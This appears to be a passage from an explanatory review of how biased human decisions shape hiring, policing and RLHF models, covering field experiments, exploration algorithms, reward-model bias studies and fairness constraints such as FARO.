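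On one part of the data, the researchers trained a model to estimate each person's risk from the recorded features, race and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object. The stated reason stood in for information that officers have and a record might omit. On the other part, the researchers cancelled the searches of people whose estimated risk fell below a threshold, and lowered the threshold for Black people step by step. They always kept half of the searches, but Black people's share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%.

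They then trained new models that could not use the stated reasons. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model that predicted contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population. Models that predicted whether someone would be searched, or that counted cancelled searches as finding nothing, placed more Black people in that half.

The simulation shows that the reversal can happen with limited data. It is not evidence that a reversal happened in New York, because the simulated officers followed the theory's rule exactly. Real officers may rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another, and Rambachan and Roth say that either could change the conclusion. The analysis also starts after the stop, so it doesn't account for any prejudice in police decisions about whom to stop.

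### How much noise a biased recruiter needs

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) shows that a hiring model can choose better than the recruiters it would replace, even when it is trained on a target that inherits bias, but only if the recruiters were inconsistent enough.

In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate for an interview. Type 1 candidates pass with probability p₁, which is higher than Type 0's probability p₀. But the recruiter is prejudiced against Type 1 and chooses it with a probability q of no more than ½. The recruiter chooses Type 1 at all only because of noise, such as the effect of the weather on the recruiter's mood, or differences between one recruiter and the next. The dataset shows who received an offer and counts everyone else as a zero, whether they failed the interview or never had one. A model trained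 on it will always choose Type 1 if

qp₁ > (1 − q)p₀,

and otherwise will always choose Type 0.

Suppose Type 1 candidates pass 60% of their interviews and Type 0 candidates pass 30%. If recruiters choose Type 1 in 40% of cases, then 24% of all cases are successful Type 1 interviews and 18% are successful Type 0 interviews, and the model always chooses Type 1, the better type. This changes when recruiters choose Type 1 in less than one third of cases. At 25%, for example, the shares are 15% and 22.5%, so the model never chooses Type 1 and does worse than the recruiters it replaces.

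Smaller differences in quality require more noise. With pass rates of 40% and 36%, recruiters would have to choose the better type at least 47% of the time, almost at random. If the two types are equally good, the tipping point is one half, so the slightest prejudice makes the model reject Type 1 every time. Cowgill's condition therefore helps disfavoured candidates most when they are much better than their rivals, and doesn't help them if they are only equally good.

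If the dataset also showed who had an interview, the firm could estimate p₁ and p₀ directly by dividing each type's offers by its interviews. With enough data, any amount of noise would then be sufficient, as long as it was unrelated to the candidates' quality.

If the model instead learned to predict the recruiters' choices, no amount of noise would help, because they choose Type 1 less than half the time. Noise is useful only because it leads to a test by someone else, such as an interviewer who finds out whether a disfavoured candidate let through by accident is any good. An annotator who approves a woman by accident adds an approval to the dataset, but no evidence about whether it was right.

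Cowgill draws two further conclusions that go against common practice. Labels from experts may be less useful than labels from novices if the experts are more consistent in their biases. A very close fit to past decisions may also be a bad sign, because a model fits best when recruiters were consistent and it copies them.

### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer. Over about a year, the model scored roughly 40,000 new applications, and about 800 had at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. A random draw decided whether each of the 800 got an interview automatically or went through the usual human screening. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

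Human screeners approved about half of the 800 without the model's help. Another 30% got an interview only if the draw guaranteed them one, and the rest withdrew. Comparing the two arms of the experiment therefore shows how well candidates did when the model chose them but the screeners would have rejected them.

About 37% of these candidates passed their interviews and received an offer. According to Cowgill, they were 14% more likely to do so than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept the offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The gains came from non-traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

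The random draw makes this strong evidence that a model trained on biased decisions can find good people whom the decision-makers missed. But the sample is small. If half of the 800 had a guaranteed interview, the crucial 30% were about 120 people, of whom about 44 received an offer. The experiment also only added interviews, because applicants whom the model scored below 10% still went to the human screeners. If the model had replaced the screeners, some applicants would have lost interviews, and the experiment can't show which groups they would have come from.

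Evidence on the role of noise is weaker still. Cowgill writes that the largest gains came from candidates whom screeners had tended to reject but had judged inconsistently, which fits the theory. But the 2020 draft's section on noise contains only a heading, so the size of this effect is unclear.

The experiment also shows that auditing a model by its explanations can be misleading. A model can penalise a trait, such as inexperience, and still help people who have it, if human screeners penalise it more. Cowgill found that the model's weight on a trait often had the opposite sign to the model's effect on the chances of candidates with that trait.

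Screeners agreed with the model's choice in 85% of cases when they knew it, compared with 60% when they didn't. Participants in the resume experiment with biased AI advice followed recommendations in a similar way. Adding the screeners' ratings to the model's score barely improved predictions of interview success, so having screeners check the model's choices would probably not have improved the results.

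### Seeking out neglected candidates

Accidental noise is a slow and haphazard way to learn about the people recruiters overlook. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) tested an algorithm that seeks out such people. Their data covered 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their resumes, and the firm hired about 10% of the people it interviewed.

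The researchers trained an ordinary supervised model on interviews from 2016 and 2017. It estimates p̂(x), the chance that the firm would hire an applicant with features x after an interview, and selects the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploration algorithm starts from the same estimate and adds a bonus:

score(x) = p̂(x) + 1.96 · √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

Here x̄ is the average of the features, and V adds up how far people in the training data differ from that average. The bonus is large for applicants unlike the people whose results the firm already has, and it shrinks as the firm interviews more people like them.

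Suppose the only feature is a trait that 100 of 2,500 past interviewees had. Applicants with the trait get a bonus of 19 percentage points, and everyone else gets 1 point. An applicant with the trait and a 10% chance of being hired therefore ranks above an applicant who has a 25% chance but lacks the trait. After 300 more interviews with people who have the trait, their bonus drops to 9 points. If the results of those interviews are poor, the algorithm will then select fewer people with the trait.

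Both algorithms chose from applicants in 2018 and early 2019 and selected as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

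Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters on hiring, but only exploration selected more Black and Hispanic applicants. They made up 13% of the applicant pool and 24.3% of exploration's selections, which is a gap in their favour under demographic parity. When the exploration algorithm had no data on race, ethnicity or gender, their share of selections was 14%, and its hiring results were only slightly worse. Forcing the supervised model to match the make-up of the applicant pool worked badly, with an estimated hiring rate of about 10%. The researchers blame the quota for requiring about the same number of minority applicants in every batch, however strong or weak they were.

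The supervised model, which learned from outcomes, selected less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. Bias reversal might have led it to favour these applicants. The result is still consistent with Rambachan and Roth's theorem, because the theorem applies only if recruiters act on information missing from the data, and Li, Raymond and Bergman found little sign of that. Training on outcomes therefore does not guarantee a fairer result than copying biased decisions.

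### Estimating interviews that never happened

Most of the people the algorithms selected never had an interview, so nobody knows whether the firm would have hired them. Li, Raymond and Bergman addressed this problem in three ways.

The simplest test looked only at applicants who had been interviewed. The researchers built a model that imitated the recruiters and compared the applicants it rated highest with those the supervised model rated highest. Where the two models disagreed, the firm had hired 5% to 8% of the applicants preferred by the imitation model and 17% to 20% of those preferred by the supervised model. But recruiters might still be good at weeding out hopeless applicants, who would not appear in this comparison because they were not interviewed.

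The estimates in the table come from reweighting. If recruiters interview one in twenty applicants of a certain kind, each interviewee counts as twenty applicants. Suppose an algorithm selects 100 such people, and recruiters interviewed 5 of them and hired 2. The estimate is that the firm would have hired 40 of the 100 if it had interviewed them all. This works only if the 5 were typical of the 100. That is more plausible here than in policing, because recruiters chose whom to interview without meeting the applicants and saw little that was not in the data.

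The third approach tests that assumption. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If strict screeners had noticed signs of quality missing from the data, the applicants they let through should have done better in interviews, but those applicants did not. The researchers also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. Among them, applicants with high scores from either the exploration model or the supervised model were more likely to get the job than those with low scores. High scorers on the exploration model were also more likely than low scorers to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the supervised model were less likely to be.

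All three approaches indicate that the recruiters were choosing badly, so that conclusion is fairly secure. It is less certain how well the exploration algorithm would learn in practice. It could update its estimates only with people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed 5 of them, it learned only from those 5. Over 16 months, neither algorithm showed clear signs of learning. In a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger, the exploration algorithm detected the improvement much sooner than the supervised model, which hardly ever selected them.

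### The likeness to active learning

An exploration algorithm, like an active learner, chooses whose outcome it will learn. The main practical difference is that every label takes the same effort to get in active learning, while a firm that interviews a weak candidate wastes its employees' time. The exploration algorithm therefore has to balance learning against picking good people.

Uncertainty sampling and the exploration bonus also measure uncertainty differently. Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 people of one kind and hired 500, and interviewed 4 people of another kind and hired 1. Uncertainty sampling would choose the first kind because their predicted chance is exactly 50%, although the firm would learn almost nothing from one more result. The exploration bonus would be larger for the second kind. At a firm that hires one interviewee in ten, few predictions exceed 50%, so uncertainty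 sampling would mostly choose the applicants with the highest predictions. The supervised model also chose this way, and it selected the fewest Black and Hispanic applicants. An active learner meant to help neglected groups should therefore look for people about whom it has little data, not just for predictions near 50%.

As with adaptive sampling, a better choice of whom to assess doesn't help if the biased person also supplies the labels, because exploration can add missing labels but can't correct wrong ones.

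### Biased interviewers

Exploration in hiring therefore works only if the interview is a better test than the resume screening, and interviewers can be biased too. At the firm that Li, Raymond and Bergman studied, the hiring team graded candidates on technical skills, communication and "cultural fit", then voted. The researchers acknowledge that managers' biases may affect these outcomes, and describe their results as improvements by the firm's own standards.

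Suppose half of all men and half of all women are qualified. Interviewers pass 80% of the qualified men, 40% of the qualified women and nobody else, so the recorded success rates are 40% for men and 20% for women. An exploration algorithm with little data on women will select many of them for interviews at first. As the results come in, its exploration bonus for women will shrink, its estimate of their success rate will settle near 20%, and it will select men instead. Exploration will have given some women a chance, but the algorithm will still end up reproducing the interviewers' prejudice.

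Cowgill extends the noise condition to this case. If interviewers unfairly discount Type 1's successes by a fraction δ, the model chooses Type 1 only if

q(1 − δ)p₁ > (1 − q)p₀.

Since q is at most ½, no amount of noise can meet this condition once (1 − δ)p₁ falls to p₀ or below. With pass rates of 60% and 30%, that happens when the discount reaches one half. With equal pass rates, any discount makes the condition impossible to meet.

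The double-blind design of Cowgill's experiment doesn't remove this problem. Interviewers didn't know which candidates the model had chosen, but they still met each candidate face to face. The measure of code written after hiring is harder for a prejudiced interviewer to distort, but it covers only people who passed the interview.

Li, Raymond and Bergman also looked at later job performance. Applicants whom the recruiters were likely to choose did no better in the job than others, and did worse by some measures, while applicants whom the algorithms scored higher tended to get better ratings. However, only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating, and managers' ratings can be biased too. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants whom the exploration algorithm selected did not fall over the 16 months, so their interview results were evidently not poor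 enough to reduce it. But neither algorithm learned much, so this is only weak evidence that the interviewers were fair.

Finding contraband is a more objective outcome than getting a job offer, but police can bias it too. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers neither fabricate evidence against Black people nor ignore evidence against white people. If officers did either, the records of contraband would be biased, and bias reversal might not occur.

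Automation could also reduce the variety of decisions that later models learn from. Recruiters at different firms have different prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one may get a chance elsewhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares hiring decisions by language models from ten providers and warns that shared biases could exclude some groups across the whole labour market. Firms would then have few outcomes from those groups to learn from, even if their interviewers were perfectly fair.

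## Language models trained on human preferences

Language models like those that screen job applicants learn part of their behaviour from human judgements. A model trained only to predict text can answer a question in many ways, including bad ones. Developers therefore ask annotators which answers are better and train the model to give more like them. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it usually has three stages:

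1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, which produces the reference model.
2. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices.
3. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

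Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the chance that an annotator prefers y to another answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives the annotator a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one answer's score is higher by 1, the chance of choosing it is 73%. The annotator's choice is the observed label, while the true label is whichever answer is better for the model's purpose. The formula has no term for the difference between these two labels.

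### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

The penalty in the third stage is a weight λ times the KL divergence between the adjusted model and the reference model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the result of ideal training with this penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ).

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability of giving answer y, and π* is the probability after training. The smaller λ is, the more a difference in score matters.

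Suppose the reference model gives a stereotyped answer and a neutral one equally often, and raters prefer the stereotyped answer in 60% of comparisons. The stereotyped answer's score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the trained model gives it about 98% of the time.

Most of the annotators could be unprejudiced. If a fifth of them always choose the stereotyped answer and the rest choose at random, the stereotyped answer wins 60% of comparisons, 20% from the first group and 40% from the second.

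The table shows how often the trained model gives the stereotyped answer for other values.

| Comparisons that favour the stereotyped answer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |

The model reproduces the annotators' split when λ is 1 and exaggerates it, in either direction, when the penalty is weaker. In the bottom row, a modest majority against the stereotype nearly eliminates it from the model's output, so preference training can also make a model much fairer than its annotators.

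The example assumes that only two answers are possible, that the reference model gives them equally often, that the reward model fits the 60% exactly, and that training reaches the ideal result. If the reference model gave the stereotyped answer only 1% of the time, training would raise that to 37% rather than to 98%. Real reward models also learn from many prompts at once and fit each one imperfectly.

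### Evidence on whether training adds bias

In a direct test, ordinary preference training made a model more helpful but also widened the differences between groups. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, first fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 prompts, using only conversations that did not mention people. They then trained it for 1,000 steps to score well on a public reward model, using pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. On a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, this model had a larger gap between groups than any of four versions trained with a correction.

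The starting model treated groups evenly but gave everyone poor answers, which left little room for differences between groups. Any gain in ability may therefore widen the gap somewhat. The experiment also used only one small language model and one reward model.

The reward model was part of the cause. It gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This bonus alone would do no harm, because training compares only answers to the same prompt, so a bonus shared by all of them cancels out. Harm arises when the ranking of answers depends on the group. If a warm answer scores highest for a woman and a direct one for a man, the language model learns to write differently for each. After training, answers written for one group did score better under that group's prompt than answers written for the other group, even after Demir and colleagues swapped the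 demographic words.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) had ten reward models score the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in standard American English and in African American English. Eight gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the differences were small and changed direction with the task. On average, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English. Because only the prompt changed, these differences don't show that a language model would learn to give either group of speakers worse answers.

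An earlier study, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), did find that reward models rank answers less accurately in African American English. The researchers translated 1,843 benchmark comparisons into the dialect and checked how often 17 reward models scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

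All 17 models also scored mainstream answers above their translations into African American English. But a program had made the translations, and speakers of the dialect had rated its earlier output only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts from human writers and translators, nine models significantly favoured the African American English version and six the mainstream one. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to awkward wording in the program's translations, although Mire and colleagues scored the human texts without any prompt, which makes that result harder to interpret.

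Stereotype tests show why an overall score can mislead. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 models with StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation. The table gives the results for Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model.

| Kind of stereotype | Pairs in which the stereotyped continuation scored higher |
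|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |
| All pairs | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral because the biases cancel out. The result for religion is uncertain because it comes from only 78 pairs, but the results for gender and profession fit a wider pattern. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly opposed either. On race, seven favoured the stereotypes and seven opposed them.

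Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. This is plausible, but the annotators may not be responsible for either result. How well a reward model avoided racial stereotypes depended largely on which family of language models it was built from. A biased reward model is therefore weak evidence that the annotators were biased, because the bias may have come from the text used to train the underlying model.

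### Inconsistent and strained annotators

RLHF treats each choice as evidence of a preference, but some annotators have no settled preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the model offered help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two versions of essentially the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

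To measure inconsistency in PluriHarms, the researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency was associated with leniency and was not neutral noise. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and classified each request by majority vote, with a cut-off of 50 points. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's classification for 18.6% of requests. They also count 17 changes when the panels came only from the more consistent half and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, filtering out the inconsistent annotators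 changed only about 11% of classifications.

Neither figure shows that the new classifications were better. The measure compares ratings of different requests on the same theme, so it can penalise people who distinguish carefully between them. Someone who rates a request for advice on avoiding self-harm at 10 and a request for self-harm instructions at 90 may count as inconsistent, while someone who rates both at 90 does not. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves reward models.

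The filter's standard is how consistently annotators agree with themselves, so a person who always favours the stereotyped answer meets it perfectly. But race, gender and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude one demographic group.

Annotators' judgements may also shift with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for such temporary states. They hypothesise that people under sustained stress, such as from reading about abuse and violence, start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If a fraction f of the labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 points, an even split becomes 53%. In the earlier two-answer example with λ at 0.1,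 the model would then give the comforting answer 77% of the time.

Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift. It might not give a much more precise measurement of the shift either, because people who share an employer and a workload may make similar choices. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent people.

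The audit so far has only predictions, no data. If the hypothesis is right, annotators' preference for comfort should grow with their exposure to distressing material. The trained models should offer the most comfort on prompts about trauma or loneliness and change little on neutral questions. They should also suggest practical help later and refuse less often when a request could call for either support or a safety refusal. Models from companies with different working conditions should differ most on distressing prompts.

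Outsiders can test the models' answers, but only the companies have the records needed to test the link with exposure. Even a successful audit would show only what the same annotators would have chosen without the strain, and those choices would still reflect any lasting prejudice.

### Averaging away a minority's preferences

A single reward model also has to combine the preferences of people who want different things, which can disadvantage a minority even if no annotator is prejudiced. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one kind of answer and 30% prefer another, and the reference model gives both equally often. If λ is 0.1, the odds after training are (7/3)¹⁰ in favor of the majority's answer, so the model gives the minority's preferred answer about once in 4,800 attempts.

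Real reward models appear to reflect some groups' views better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people's opinions overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, including people from the American South and people with less formal education.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried training separate reward models. They simulated 60 annotators in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Annotators followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. An algorithm sorted the 971 comparisons into three clusters without using the true group labels, and the researchers trained one reward model for each cluster.

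Overall agreement with the annotators' choices rose from 46.9% with a single reward model to 67.9% with three. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Agreement improved for every group, but the group that had been the best served became the worst served.

The experiment supports separating conflicting preferences, but it doesn't show a majority outvoting a minority, because each group had 20 annotators even though the paper calls one the majority. The single reward model was a weak baseline, since it did worse than a coin toss. With a quarter of the annotators held out for testing, each group had only about 80 test comparisons, so a 6-point change in the gap could easily be due to chance.

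The reward model is judged here by how well it predicts each group's own preferences. That is reasonable for the length of an answer, where people can legitimately differ. If the groups differed in prejudice instead, the prejudiced annotators would get a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately than before.

### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Fairness constraints similar to those used for hiring and lending models can also be applied in RLHF. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FARO, which trains a reward model to predict annotators' choices and penalizes it for predicting them better for some groups than for others. The penalty grows during training as long as the gap exceeds a chosen limit. FARO has versions based on demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. The counterfactual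 version, as the paper defines it, compares groups among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

Reward models trained on PRISM were tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A typical ambiguous question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The table shows bias scores on ambiguous questions, where zero means no bias towards stereotypes.

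| Language model | Original | FARO, demographic parity | FARO, equalized odds | FARO, counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy on the questions never dropped by more than 2 percentage points. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same data without the constraint, so ordinary preference training might have produced some or all of the improvement.

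Choi and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among the options instead of training a language model on the scores. Success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text. Demir and colleagues found that one correction did well on such questions, but the corrected model inserted short demographic phrases into its written answers.

FARO comes with theorems about language models trained on its scores. One shows that such a model's unfairness can exceed the reference model's by at most √(2 × KL divergence). In the 60%-to-98% example, the divergence is about 0.61, so the bound allows an increase of 1.1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the model in that example. Under another theorem, a language model trained with FARO's scores will be at least as fair as one trained with unconstrained scores, apart from a small error.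 "Fair" here again refers to how well the scores match annotators' choices in each group.

That definition is the method's main weakness when annotators are prejudiced. Suppose they usually prefer stereotyped answers about women and neutral answers about men. A reward model that predicts both sets of choices with 90% accuracy satisfies the constraint, because there is no gap in accuracy, but it still rewards stereotypes about women. The equal opportunity measure had the same flaw in the example of a hundred men and a hundred women. In PRISM, moreover, the demographic information describes the participants themselves. Predicting men's and women's choices equally well is worthwhile, but it doesn't require answers about men and women to be free of stereotypes.

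### Written principles and AI judges

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) treats recorded choices as distorted versions of an unbiased human preference, with social bias as one cause of the distortion. Assuming that this preference exists doesn't identify it, so someone has to specify it, often by preparing the data. *C2PO* (2025) points out that fairness methods for preference training often need demographic labels or hand-selected examples.

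Demir and colleagues wrote their standard down. With help from experts, they drew up a policy for deciding when a person's race or gender should affect an answer, when it should not, and when either is acceptable. Their most successful correction applies only to prompts where it should not. For a prompt x about a woman and a matching prompt about a man, it penalises the gap

average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)),

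where y is an answer written for the woman, y′ is an answer written for the man, and τ changes the demographic words in y′ so that it refers to a woman. It does the same under the man's prompt. Both scores in each gap come from the same prompt, so a bonus for one group's prompts can't distort the comparison.

This version received the best ratings for even-handed answers, but none of the corrections fully prevented bias from growing during training. The corrections also use the reward model's scores to measure quality, so two equally condescending answers would pass. The researchers acknowledge that people could dispute their policy, and they chose not to publish their detailed rules for rating answers.

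Written principles can also replace some of the human comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers according to a list of principles, and its choices help train the reward model. Principles have an advantage over comparisons because people can read them, argue about them and change them before training starts. A principle such as "give the same advice whatever the person's race" also sets a standard that prejudiced annotators' choices might never reflect.

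An AI judge that replaces human annotators can be biased too. Choi and colleagues cite research in which gender and appeals to authority influenced language models acting as judges, much as they influence people. An AI judge may also be more consistent than a crowd, which would make its mistakes more damaging. If human annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of a stereotyped answer, its lead is ln 1.5. If an AI judge picks it 95 times out of 100, the lead is ln 19, and the trained model will give that answer 95% of the time even with λ at 1. A judge that applied a good principle as consistently would suppress the stereotype just as strongly.

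The wording of a prompt can also change a model's bias, but instructions don't reliably remove it. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared sentences that differed only in a pronoun, Skywork-8B scored the male version above the female one in 73% of pairs. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the text reduced this to 61%. Elle's 2025 study found no evidence that prompts could steer the seven reward models it tested away from their social biases. Those models were older, so current AI judges may follow written principles better.

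A reward model can also avoid stereotypes at the expense of relevance. Of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most strongly, but it scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. A language model trained on such scores could learn to avoid stereotypes by changing the subject.

Using several AI judges helps only if their mistakes differ, as with human annotators. Demir and colleagues took the median rating of three AI judges, which limits the influence of any one of them. But one judge came from the Qwen family of models, as did the language model under test and the model underlying the reward model, so these three may make some of the same mistakes. The judges in that study only evaluated answers. None of the studies described here trained one model on human comparisons and another on an AI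 judge's comparisons, then compared the two models' social biases.

Such an experiment could use the same prompts, answers and λ for both models. Before training, the researchers could test both the human annotators and the AI judge with counterfactual queries that swap the race or gender in each comparison. This test would miss answers that are equally bad for both groups. To catch those, people who know the subject and the groups concerned would have to check a sample of answers without seeing what the annotators or the AI judge chose.
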